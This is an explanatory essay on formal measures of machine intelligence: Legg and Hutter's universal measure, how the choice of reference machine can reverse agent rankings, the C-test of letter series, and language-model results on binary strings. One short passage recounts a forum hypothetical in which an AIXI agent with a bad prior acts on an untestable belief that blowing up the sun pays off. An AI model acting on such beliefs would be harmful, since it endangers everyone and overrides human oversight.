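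He then proves a No Free Lunch theorem for this version. If no machine ever returns to an earlier state during the test, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, AIXI, Deep Blue and an agent that acts at random all score 0.5. This is because for every machine that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, there is another that gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. The agent has never been in that state before, so it cannot tell from its history which of the two machines it is facing. Hibbard argues that the real universe meets this condition, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from returning to an earlier state.

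The theorem shows a problem with equal weights but gives no reason to reject simplicity weights. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments whose past helps an agent predict their future, which he describes as the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. His last proposal keeps weights based on program length, but it sets limits on that length and replaces the abstract Turing machine with an ordinary numerical programming language. Numbers make it easier to recognise that a new situation resembles an old one, and people use numerical programs to predict the physical world. He published the bias result and the finite version again in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011).

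### Is the world simple?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject the assumption that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argue that "simplicity" is vague, and say they know of no serious foundation for the assumption. They distinguish it from a more modest defence of Occam's razor in machine learning, which is that simple hypotheses are a good way to learn from limited data, whether or not the truth is simple. They add that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature, where particles form molecules and galaxies, and individual people form firms and nations.

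The complaint about vagueness is less convincing against Υ than against the razor in general, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once one has chosen a machine. The examples from nature are also inconclusive, because a short program can produce very intricate results, so a universe full of galaxies and firms could still have simple laws. But Dominitz and Manski are right that Legg and Hutter never show that simple environments are more probable. Legg and Hutter only report that people generally consider using the razor rational.

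There is some evidence on the other side. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) uses neural networks to compress the labels in real data sets, which puts an upper limit on the labels' Kolmogorov complexity. It finds that real data are much simpler than random data would be, and that neural networks are biased toward simple data too. This is good evidence that the problems people give to computers have a lot of structure, but it doesn't show that each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's probability.

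Dominitz and Manski also point out that averaging over possibilities is only one way to make decisions under uncertainty. The maximin rule selects the choice with the best worst-case outcome. The minimax-regret rule selects the choice whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Nothing in decision theory makes any of these rules more intelligent than the others, so Legg and Hutter's use of an average is a further assumption.

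However, neither alternative can rank agents over all computable environments. Every agent's worst outcome is zero, because some environments never give any reward. To see why regret fails too, imagine a lock that gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's first 20 choices between up and down match a secret code. There are over a million possible codes, so for any agent there is at least one code that it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of entering. With longer codes, the shortfall from the best possible reward gets as close to 1 as one likes, even for AIXI. The alternatives become useful only if someone first narrows the class to realistic environments. Dominitz and Manski would welcome that step, since they consider specifying a realistic set of possibilities central to intelligence, though they admit that "realistic" is hard to define.

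Hutter helped create the measure, but in *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World* (2014), he and Peter Sunehag accept much of the criticism and call the choice of reference machine arbitrary. Simple hypotheses can't be the likely ones on every machine, so they treat Occam's razor as an instruction to find a machine on which it is true, rather than as a fact about the world. Their agent learns a machine on which both its environment and good policies have short programs, using an iterative procedure that generalises a standard statistical method for improving a model. A person who moves to a new city does something similar when they learn to think "take the ring road" instead of listing every turn.

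This is an attractive way to design an agent, but it can't fix the measure. If each agent learns a machine suited to its own surroundings, their scores are no longer on the same scale. The examiner could avoid this by picking one machine for everybody, but would then have to decide which world it should suit.

### Other ways to set the weights

The most direct way to stop the shortest programs from dominating is to set a minimum program length, but anyone can get around it by adding instructions that do nothing. To exclude simple environments reliably, a tester would have to know that no shorter program produces the same environment, and no algorithm can establish that in general. Excluding simple environments also makes the scale less useful for comparing weak agents, because their scores differ only in those environments.

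Legg and Hutter themselves suggest including running time. Levin complexity, written Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for about a million steps has a complexity of 40, the same as a 30-bit program that runs for about a thousand steps. Including running time makes the complexity computable, which is necessary for a test. It also matches ordinary usage, since few people would call a program simple if it took a billion years to finish. But it doesn't solve the domination problem, because the weights still shrink quickly, and it assumes that environments that are slow to compute are less important.

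*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises using simplicity weights in place of a real measure of difficulty. One could instead weight an environment by the length of its simplest good solution. But infinitely many environments share the same solution, such as always choosing "up", so these weights wouldn't have a finite total. One would still have to decide how to divide the weight among the environments at each level of difficulty. This matters less for a test, because a tester can choose a fixed number of problems at each level. The 2013 work also warns that performance may not follow complexity neatly, as a very intelligent agent might do worse than a less intelligent one on some problems.

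Alexander drops weights and compares two agents by a vote among environments. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, and a mathematical rule called a free ultrafilter determines which sets of environments are enough to win. No finite set can change the result, so a short list of environments can't dominate it. A serious drawback is that nobody can write such a rule down, although mathematicians can prove that such rules exist. The vote also ignores how much better one agent did than the other.

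The remaining option is to fit the weights to the real world. In their survey of tests, Legg and Hutter propose measuring an environment's complexity given some background knowledge, such as Wikipedia. An environment that involves driving in London would need a very long program from scratch, but a much shorter one if the program could look up the facts. Hibbard's numerical language is a milder step in the same direction, and a thorough version would also have to include other agents. Of all the repairs, this one best answers Dominitz and Manski, because the weights would rest on evidence about the world and not on simplicity alone. But it would make the measure less universal than Legg and Hutter wanted, because Wikipedia is a human product and an agent that had never encountered human culture would start at a disadvantage.

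## Does the ranking of agents depend on the language in which simplicity is measured?

The ranking depends on the reference machine, the language in which program length is measured. If two agents ever act differently after the same history, at a point where reward still counts, one reference machine will rank the first agent higher and another will rank the second higher. Legg and Hutter knew that program lengths depend on the machine, but they expected the difference to be small for "reasonable" machines. Later work showed that even a small difference can reverse the ranking. It is still unclear whether the machines people would actually choose rank agents in roughly the same order.

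### Why a few bits matter so much

The invariance theorem limits how many bits a change of machine can add to a program. In Υ, even a few extra bits matter, because each one halves an environment's weight.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) gives an extreme example. On a natural machine, a random program prints a given string of a million coin tosses with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints that string when its program is 0. When a program starts with 1, it ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the natural machine would. The second machine is still universal and adds only one bit to any ordinary program, but a random program makes it print the string with a probability of at least 1/2.

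The same trick reverses the ranking of the specialist and the generalist in the earlier three-environment example. The specialist was perfect only in the 5-bit environment. In the new language, the program 0 produces that environment, and every old program has a 1 added in front. The shortest programs for the three environments now have 3, 4 and 1 bits instead of 2, 3 and 5. The generalist's score rises from 0.244 to 0.413, but the specialist's rises from 0.106 to 0.538.

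The invariance theorem does guarantee that a very large lead survives a change of machine. Suppose that moving from machine A to machine B lengthens programs by at most c bits, and moving back lengthens them by at most d bits. No score can then fall by more than a factor of 2^c or rise by more than a factor of 2^d, so an agent that leads on A by a factor of more than 2^(c+d) also leads on B. In the example, c is 1 and d is 4, so the guarantee requires a lead of more than 32-fold, and the generalist had only a 2.3-fold lead. If c and d are 1,000 each, no lead can be large enough, because scores cannot exceed 1 and every agent scores more than 2^(−2,000). Every agent reaches that score because an environment that always gives the maximum reward has a program much shorter than 2,000 bits.

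### Why prediction is safer than action

A predictor can recover from a bad choice of machine. In the earlier example of a sequence with a 100-bit program, the universal mixture makes at most 138 poor predictions. A machine that adds 1,000 bits to the program raises that limit to 1,524, which is still finite however long the sequence is. However, Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the error bounds can be arbitrarily large for any particular sequence. On a short sequence, a predictor with a bad machine may never recover.

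Predictors recover from a poor choice of language because they see the next bit whatever they predicted, and their mistakes don't change the sequence. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and some of those actions are irreversible. If its weights make a safe action look dangerous, it may avoid that action and never find out that it was safe. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

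### Heaven or hell on the first move

Leike and Hutter worked out what this means for Υ. Their version of the measure discounts future rewards and covers a slightly larger class of environments. This class includes some environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and some that may stop responding, which one can think of as the agent's death.

Their main tool is a lemma about mixing. A mixture is universal if it gives every environment in the class some positive weight and a program can approximate the weights from below. If we shrink all the weights in any universal mixture ξ to 1% of their size and give the other 99% to a single environment ν, both conditions still hold, so the new mixture, 0.99ν + 0.01ξ, is also universal. In effect, this is a change of programming language that gives ν a very short program.

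Now let ν be an environment in which the agent's first action determines all its rewards. If the agent starts with "up", it goes to heaven and receives a reward of 1 forever. If it starts with "down", it goes to hell and receives 0 forever. When ν has a weight of 0.999, every agent that starts with "up" scores more than 0.999 and every agent that starts with "down" scores less than 0.001. Only an agent that chooses its first action at random can score in between. On this machine, everything an agent does after its first action changes its score by less than 0.001, so Υ can't be what Genewein and colleagues suggest it is, a continuous score that, with the right algorithms, improves in principle with more computing power and data.

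A corollary turns this example against AIXI. Take an AIXI built on any machine, where it has the highest possible score, and note its first action. Let ν send that action to hell and all other first actions to heaven, and use the mixture 0.99ν + 0.01ξ as the new measure:

- AIXI's new score is 0.99 × 0 plus 0.01 times its old score, which is at most 0.01.
- Any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99 × 1, or 0.99.

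An agent that takes a different first action and then does nothing forever therefore scores at least 0.98 higher than AIXI. Proving this doesn't require running AIXI, because with two actions there are only two possible versions of ν, both have short programs, and one of them must be the right one. An AIXI built on the new machine would start with the other action and have the highest score there.

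The result doesn't depend on discounting or on the larger class of environments. In the original measure, heaven can give its whole reward of 1 at once. Hibbard's chess construction can assign this environment a weight of 1/2 and all others a combined weight of less than 0.001. AIXI then scores less than 0.001, while agents that take a different first action score at least 0.5.

Without weights, one agent would rank above another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens when the class of environments includes all computable ones. If two agents act differently after some history, some environment reproduces that history and then gives the first agent maximum reward forever and the second minimum reward forever, while another environment does the opposite.

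This also limits a reply in *Realism about the external world* (2026). The paper builds a theory on the same universal probabilities and counts a claim as one of the theory's predictions only if it holds for every universal machine. The rule makes sense for prediction, where many theorems hold for every machine, but applying it to agents would leave no ranking.

### How AIXI can score near the bottom

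In the previous corollary, Leike and Hutter change the measure and keep AIXI fixed. They also do the reverse, keeping the measure fixed and building AIXI on a bad machine, using what they call a dogmatic prior.

For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture until the agent departs from the policy, then gives zero reward forever. A new mixture can combine this environment with the universal mixture in a ratio of 100 to 1. The two parts produce the same observations until the agent departs, so an agent that follows the policy never gets evidence against the environment that punishes departure. Departing has an expected value of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, even if the universal mixture would have given the maximum reward. AIXI using the new mixture will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects a reward of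 more than 0.01 from doing so.

For example, suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each bit the agent predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior follows this policy and gets a third of the possible reward, less than it would get by guessing at random. It would do well at this task if it maximized only the next reward, because later punishment wouldn't affect its choices.

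The threshold of 0.01 can be much lower. If it is low enough, AIXI follows the policy until discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible, so in every environment it earns almost exactly what the policy would earn. The theorem about look-up tables holds for copies of any agent, not only of AIXI, so computable agents can come arbitrarily close to any score that an agent can reach, including the lowest. If AIXI is given a dogmatic prior for a computable policy that scores near the minimum, it will score near the minimum too.

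The dogmatic mixture can also be used to measure intelligence. The AIXI agent that follows the policy then gets the highest score, so the policy itself scores almost as high. The same is true of any computable policy, so on a suitable machine even an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

The heaven-or-hell environment leads to the same conclusion more quickly. If the policy's first action leads to heaven, the policy scores at least 0.99, and no agent can score more than 1. But every other agent that starts with the same action also scores at least 0.99. The dogmatic mixture is more selective because it penalizes departures from the policy at any point during the cycles that matter.

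### Would a limit on interpreters exclude bad machines?

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a strange machine. One could make this precise by requiring that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can imitate each other using short programs, called interpreters. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the length of these interpreters for two of their machines. The table also includes the machine that favours a million-bit string.

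| Machine | Effect | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on it | Extra bits to run its programs on an ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million-bit string | One random string becomes very probable | 1 | About a million |
| Dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01 | AIXI follows a chosen policy | 7 | Enough to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold |
| Indifference prior for m cycles | All agents tie | m | Enough to describe the ordinary machine and m |

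The last machine uses the first m bits of each program as a key to scramble the agent's first m actions. Averaged over all keys, every sequence of actions leads to the same expected rewards, so every agent gets the same score if rewards after cycle m don't count. For a lifetime of 1,000 cycles, this machine adds 1,000 bits to every ordinary program, so a limit on interpreters could exclude it.

The dogmatic machine is much harder to exclude, because it needs only seven extra bits to run ordinary programs (−log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.64). Leike's thesis adds another unnatural machine, based on what he calls the Gödel prior, that needs no extra bits to run them.

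A limit in the other direction excludes more machines, including the one with the million-bit string and those that are dogmatic about complicated policies, such as a huge table of moves. But a policy of doing nothing has a very short program, and so does the heaven-or-hell environment. Interpreters between ordinary programming languages usually take thousands of bits, so a limit loose enough to allow two such languages would probably also allow machines that are dogmatic about doing nothing.

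The requirement is also circular, as Leike and Hutter themselves note, because it assumes we already know which machine is the ordinary one. Choosing the machine with the fewest states has a similar problem, since someone must first decide what kind of machine to count states in. A limit on interpreters is still useful because it excludes the most contrived machines, but these results show that it can't guarantee a stable ranking.

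### The search for a natural machine

A stronger reply would be to find one machine that is natural in its own right. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) called this the most important and probably the hardest open problem in universal induction. He suggested listing desirable properties and checking whether any machine has all of them, or, more ambitiously, looking for the single best machine.

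Müller's attempt, the most developed, starts from the idea that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. The machine with the million-bit string can imitate the natural one after reading a single bit, but the natural one must read the whole string to imitate it. Müller imagines a random walk among universal computers. At each step, the current computer reads a random bit, and the way it would treat the rest of its input defines the next computer. If the walk visited each computer with a stable long-run frequency, that frequency could serve as the computer's natural weight.

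Müller proves that no such frequencies exist if the walk includes all universal computers. His proof constructs an endless chain of computers. The walk moves from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, from the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 29% that the walk follows the chain forever and never returns to its starting point.

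The method works for some smaller sets of computers, but none of these sets is uniquely natural. Relabelling all the outputs of a set that works, using any reversible rule that a program can carry out, gives another set that works equally well. Müller compares this to choosing whether to list the positions or the velocities of the particles first when describing a gas. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

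It is a theorem that the frequencies do not exist, but this broader conclusion rests on an informal argument. The argument is convincing against a single best machine, but it leaves open whether sensible machines lead to very different rankings of agents in practice. Two ways of describing a gas might still give nearly the same ranking.

Young proves that averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice of machine, at least for prediction. Such an average is equivalent to the mixture from some single universal machine, so it only replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights for machines. Young also shows that a predictor can correct poor weights by learning from a data set, and that its average excess error per sequence approaches zero as the data set grows. But this predictor sees each sequence in full, whereas an agent might never see what the actions it avoids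 would have led to.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes instead that researchers agree on a "Schelling point", a machine that everyone picks because they expect others to pick it. If this machine also has short interpreters for the other machines that the proofs use, the choice "matters little" for the paper's results on induction. A convention would also let researchers compare Υ scores from different studies. It wouldn't show that the resulting ranking was right, since another machine with equally short interpreters might reverse the ranking.

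### Practice, exploration and ordinary languages

Testers could also let agents get used to the machine before the test. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly on any machine if they can first practise on sample environments. The choice of machine still matters for more limited agents, including every agent that anyone could test.

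Even for AIXI, the claim holds only under certain conditions. Practice would help with the heaven-or-hell environment if the agent started afresh in each sample, because it could learn which first action to avoid. Practice wouldn't necessarily help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, because that agent expects to be punished forever if it departs from its policy, so it has no reason to experiment during practice either.

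In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant suggested that an operator could override the agent's controls and force it to try other actions. Another replied that a bad prior might lead the agent to expect great rewards for blowing up the sun. No practice session could test that belief, so the agent might still act on it later. Forcing the agent to try other actions can therefore correct only the mistaken expectations that someone can safely test.

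One could also change the agent so that it explores more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its prior is bad. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an alternative that Tor Lattimore designed to explore more than AIXI. BayesExp's average performance provably approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whatever machine it uses.

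This result is limited because the proof compares the agent with the best that anyone could do from its current position, a standard that an agent caught in an inescapable trap can easily meet. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions even when it expects them to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. Extra exploration doesn't fix the measure, because good behaviour in the distant future adds almost nothing to Υ.

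Ordinary languages, chosen without any particular agent in mind, may still rank capable agents in much the same order. In the LessWrong discussion, a participant guessed that an everyday language such as C++ would avoid the problem, but said that nobody knew. There is some reason for optimism. Bad machines are designed to break the symmetry between an environment that punishes "up" and one that punishes "down", but in an ordinary language the two should have programs of about the same length, so their effects on the ranking should roughly cancel out.

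But even a one-bit difference gives one of these environments twice the weight of the other. The symmetry also helps less in comparing capable agents that differ in subtler ways, such as how long they explore before settling on a plan. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness expected the choice of reference machine to matter, though perhaps not enough to make a useful test impossible. They considered a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which would make the scores more relevant to the real world, but chose a very simple one for their first tests because it was easier to develop. They also tried several variations of a machine, which can show whether particular agents keep their order but can't prove that agents in general will.

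## How does the C-test grade people and programs on continuing sequences?

The C-test asks its subject to continue a series of letters, such as a, d, g, j, and grades each series by the complexity of its simplest explanation. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced it in 1998, nine years before Legg and Hutter's long paper, and Hernández-Orallo developed it further in 2000. The C stands for comprehension, which its designers defined as finding the predominant pattern behind the evidence. Testers can administer the C-test, unlike Υ, but its designers first had to replace K with a complexity that a computer can calculate.

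### A complexity that a computer can find

Their replacement was Levin complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(number of steps p takes) : U(p) = x }

Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to Kt as lengthening the program by one bit. Suppose a 12-bit program prints a string in 16 steps, and a 10-bit program prints the same string in 1,024 steps. The first scores 12 + 4 = 16 and the second scores 10 + 10 = 20, so the 12-bit program is better under Kt, even though the 10-bit program is better under K because it is shorter. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) explains that the steps are operations of the reference machine, not seconds, so a faster computer doesn't make a string simpler.

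Kt is also computable because it counts running time, so a tester can rule out any program that runs for too long. Once the tester has found a program with a score of 16, a 10-bit program can beat it only by finishing in fewer than 64 steps, so the tester can stop it there. There are 2^10 programs of 10 bits and each gets 2^6 steps, for a total of about 65,000 steps. Every other length takes about the same number, so the whole search takes about a million steps.

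Each extra unit of complexity roughly doubles the number of steps in the search, so a similar search for a string with a complexity of 40 could take more than 40 trillion steps. Such searches are feasible for short puzzles but not for complex environments. The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, a later test by Legg and Veness, uses random programs as environments without searching for shorter equivalents.

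### How to write a question with one answer

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado measured complexity on a small register machine, an idealised computer with a few memory cells and very simple instructions. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the complexity of a series is basically the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. The test used complexities from 7 to 14, because easier series looked trivial to its designers and harder ones were a real challenge even for them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give three examples:

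| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first series moves three letters forward each time. The second interleaves two series. One, a, z, y, x, runs backwards through the alphabet, wrapping from a to z. The other, a, c, e, moves forward two letters at a time, so the next letter is g. In the third, the letters from b onwards form blocks of four, b d b c and c e c d, and the next block starts with d. The opening c, a doesn't fit these blocks, but it would if the series had a second b after the first, so the published item may contain a misprint.

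A tester can also leave a gap in the middle, as in a, d, _, j, m. Filling it with g is a simple case of abduction, which means inferring a missing fact that would explain the rest.

Any finite series can be continued in infinitely many ways, so to keep the questions fair, the C-test includes only series whose simplest explanation has no other explanation of similar complexity. An explanation must also account for every letter without exceptions. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a slightly looser version of the rule, called unquestionability, which allows competing explanations if they all give the same next term.

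The series a, b, d would be a bad question under either version. The next letter is g if the steps grow by one each time, but h if each letter's position in the alphabet is double the one before (1, 2, 4). Neither explanation is clearly simpler, but showing one more letter would rule one of them out.

Ordinary IQ tests have no such safeguard. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* gives the example of an IQ-style number series, 2, 2, 4, 8, 32, whose answer is 256 because each number is the product of the previous two. Other continuations are possible, but only 256 earns points.

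The C-test's rule also gives some protection against a poor choice of reference machine. If the best explanation is three instructions shorter than its nearest rival, another language can reverse their order only by changing the difference in length by at least three instructions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say the rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The explanations are only 7 to 14 instructions long, so the margin can't be very large.

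### Scoring by difficulty

The C-test draws the same number of series at random from each level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, writes the score as

I(π) = Σ h^e × (share of series at difficulty h that π continues correctly)

The sum runs over the difficulty levels h, and the tester chooses the exponent e. If e is 0, every level counts equally. If e is 1, each level counts in proportion to its difficulty, so series at level 14 count twice as much as series at level 7.

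Suppose one person solves every series up to level 10 and none beyond it, while another solves half the series at every level from 7 to 14. With e = 0 they tie at 4 points each. With e = 1 the second person wins by 42 to 34. If the weight instead halved at each level, as it does with each added bit of complexity in Υ, the first person would score almost twice as much as the second. Because the C-test has only a few levels, its total is always finite, so it can give difficult series as much weight as easy ones.

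### What happened when people took it

The designers gave the C-test to people who also took a classical IQ test. People solved fewer series as the calculated complexity rose. Those who did well on the C-test also tended to do well on the IQ test, a correlation that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call strong. But they also describe the experiment as amateur, and Hernández-Orallo later called the results preliminary.

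Designers of IQ tests usually judge how hard a question is by how many people fail it. The C-test's designers instead calculated difficulty from programs on an abstract machine, with no data about people, and this measure of complexity still predicted which series people would find hard. Such a scale could in principle apply to machines too.

The correlation with IQ is less surprising, because letter series had been a standard format in intelligence tests since the 1930s. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also acknowledge that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ.

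### A student's program beats the test

Sanghi and Dowe's 2003 program, a student project that scored above 100 on some IQ tests, also did slightly better than people overall on the C-test. It solved some of the test's high-complexity series.

The program, written in Perl, checked number and letter series against a list of familiar types and had no general method for discovering patterns. The types included arithmetic progressions (7, 10, 13, 16), geometric progressions (3, 6, 12, 24), squares, cubes and Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. They also included some hybrids, such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2. For questions about prefixes and suffixes, the program searched a list of 25,143 words.

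Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write that the result hit their research plan like a "fatal torpedo", although they maintain that it did not affect the mathematical theory behind the series. The distinction is fair, because Levin complexity indicates how much work a solver must do if it starts with only the register machine's basic instructions. A program that already contains the Fibonacci rule has much less to do. In effect, it uses a different reference machine, on which the usual series have very short explanations. A tester therefore can't judge a subject's ability from the complexity of a series without knowing what the subject started with.

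Later work has the same weakness. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, surveys about thirty programs that take intelligence tests, the earliest from the 1960s. Very few could handle more than one kind of test, and many had part or most of the solution built in. The survey recommends generating new questions automatically and drawing them from many different kinds of problem, so that a programmer can't prepare a separate trick for each. The C-test generates its questions automatically but doesn't draw them from many different kinds of problem.

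A more general program can also do well on such series. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and Welbl (2021) tested the Apperception Engine, which searches for the simplest set of rules that explains its input. They gave it 30 letter series from the C-test and *Seek Whence*, a project by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, with up to four hours for each. It got 23 right (76.7%). The same code predicted 97.3% of 256 grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and 73.3% of 30 rhythms and tunes.

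*Making sense of sensory input* (2019), an earlier version of the work, describes the result on letter series as human-level and stresses that the program had never seen such series before. It also states that the program had no hand-coded knowledge of the domain, but *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) qualifies this, since the program was given the order of the alphabet. That is little help compared with a list of ready-made patterns. The program's score on the series is more informative than the Perl program's because it is accompanied by results from very different tasks, and the C-test alone couldn't have distinguished the two programs.

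### Language models and short binary strings

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, make this problem harder because they may have been trained on the answers to thousands of well-known series. In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues tried to avoid this by using short strings of 0s and 1s that are unlikely to appear in training data. They estimate a string's complexity by running a very large number of small programs and counting how often each string comes out. Strings that many programs print count as simple, in line with Solomonoff's theory. They cut longer strings into blocks and combine the blocks' estimates.

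In one experiment resembling the C-test, three AI forecasting models were tested on predicting the last digit of binary strings. On strings generated by a recursive rule, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, the rate expected from chance.

The main test asks for more than the next digit. Each language model has to supply a formula that reproduces the whole string, and the score depends on what kind of formula it is:

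- A correct formula that captures a pattern earns up to 1 point.
- A correct list of the positions of the 1s earns up to 0.1.
- A program that simply prints the string earns up to 0.01.

Within each category, the score also depends on how simple the formula is relative to the string. The final score is the average over 100 binary strings. These are some of the results:

| Model | Patterns | Lists of positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
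|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Gemini (version not given) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

ChatGPT-4.5 had the best score of any language model, even though it found no patterns. Fifteen of the 28 language models scored zero, including the newest, from late 2025. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models are often worse than older ones at this kind of reasoning, and that further progress requires combining language models with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and programs.

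The scores don't support such strong conclusions. The older Gemini model scored 0.008 entirely by copying short strings, which is trivial. A newer model that looks for a pattern and fails every time scores lower than one that only copies. The zeros show that these models gave no correct formula under the conditions of the test, but the way they answered may have contributed as much to the zeros as any lack of ability.

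The penalty for copying is also questionable. Few strings can be compressed much, so printing a short string verbatim can be the best possible answer. The test is most convincing on strings with a known short rule, because a solver could have done better than copying them.

The top score on the scale also isn't a measurement. The results list both AIXI and the group's own method with a perfect score of 1. Nobody can run AIXI, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that their method excels by design, since the test uses the same method to judge how simple a formula is. The method also takes its data on short strings from a huge stock of small programs run in advance. This stock is more principled than the Perl program's list of patterns, but a high score has the same weakness as evidence of general intelligence.

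The language models did much better when the test included series of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorised formulas and leave those series out of the main score. They may be right, but such series are also easier to express as formulas, and the comparison doesn't rule out either explanation. Resampling the 100 binary strings barely changed the scores, which shows only that the results don't depend on a few unusual strings.

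*Artificiality's First Exam* instead accepts that solvers have prior knowledge. It proposes a C-test in which a language model serves as the reference machine, so a series is simple if a short prompt can produce it. On this machine, "the kings and queens of England" is a short program for a long list of names. Even an intricate number series can have a short description if it is famous, because just under 20 bits are enough to identify any entry in the standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

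The proposal therefore distinguishes between retrieving a known series and transforming it by a rule, such as adding 2 each time. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallised intelligence, which draws on knowledge, and fluid intelligence, which deals with new problems. The paper leaves open how retrieval and transformation will each affect performance in practice. The proposed machine is also less stable than a register machine, because replacing its language model with a newer one could change the difficulty of every question.

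### What a series cannot test

Even with well-chosen series, the subject only observes a pattern and guesses how it continues. Its guess has no effect on what it sees, so it never has to explore, plan or give up a reward now for a larger one later. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that a subject can do well on the C-test without fully developed perception, attention or memory. Defenders of such tests reply that finding patterns requires many other abilities, including remembering past observations and deducing whether an explanation is consistent. This is a reason to include series in an intelligence test, but the Perl program shows that a subject can score high without having those abilities in a general form.

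Legg and Hutter present Υ as the counterpart of the C-test for agents that act. Hernández-Orallo disagrees that it is the natural generalisation. In a letter series, the program that generates the letters is both the problem and the solution, so one number measures the complexity of both. In an interactive environment, the problem and the solution are different, and so their complexities can differ. To preserve the idea behind the C-test, he defines a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest policy that performs acceptably in it.

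Under this definition, a policy that is 80 bits long can't perform acceptably in any task with a difficulty above 80, because its success would show that the task's difficulty was 80 or less. Every agent with a finite program therefore scores zero beyond some level, so a tester can give all levels equal weight without getting an infinite total. Hernández-Orallo suggests weighting the tasks within each level by simplicity, so a few simple tasks may still dominate that level's score.

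In 2000 he had already proposed a more modest change, presenting the series one at a time and revealing the correct answer, or giving a reward, after each guess. This would let the subject learn during the test, and the task wouldn't need to be explained in words. But the subject's guesses still wouldn't affect what came next. That would require the kind of interactive test he and Dowe later designed.

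## Can one interactive test rank both humans and machines?

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test for any subject, from a chimpanzee to a program that makes thousands of decisions a second. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate of the subject's intelligence. The estimate becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. Researchers later gave a simplified version to people and to a learning program, and the program's average score was slightly higher.

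### Making Υ finite

Υ covers infinitely many environments, has no limit on how long each one runs, and weights them by an uncomputable complexity. An examiner could instead draw a random sample of environments, stop each after a fixed number of interactions, and use a computable complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adopt all three changes but argue that these are not enough.

Nearly all the environments in such a sample would be trivial. In their slides on the test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculate that the 256 environments with a complexity of 8 bits or less carry 99.6% of the weight. Choosing complex environments doesn't guarantee hard ones. For example, an environment with two actions might become complicated only if the agent begins with one particular sequence of 20 actions. An agent that acts at random would have less than one chance in a million of seeing the complicated part.

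Levin complexity also needs a change, because it counts the total time a program takes, and an environment never finishes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead count the longest time that the environment takes to respond to any action:

Ktmax(μ, n) = min { length of p + log₂(longest response time in the first n interactions) : p describes μ }

The limit n is necessary because some environments get slower as the interactions continue. For example, if the reward depends on whether the number of the current interaction is prime, the calculation takes longer as the numbers grow. This version of complexity also gives little weight to environments that respond slowly to the subject.

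### Balanced rewards and actions that matter

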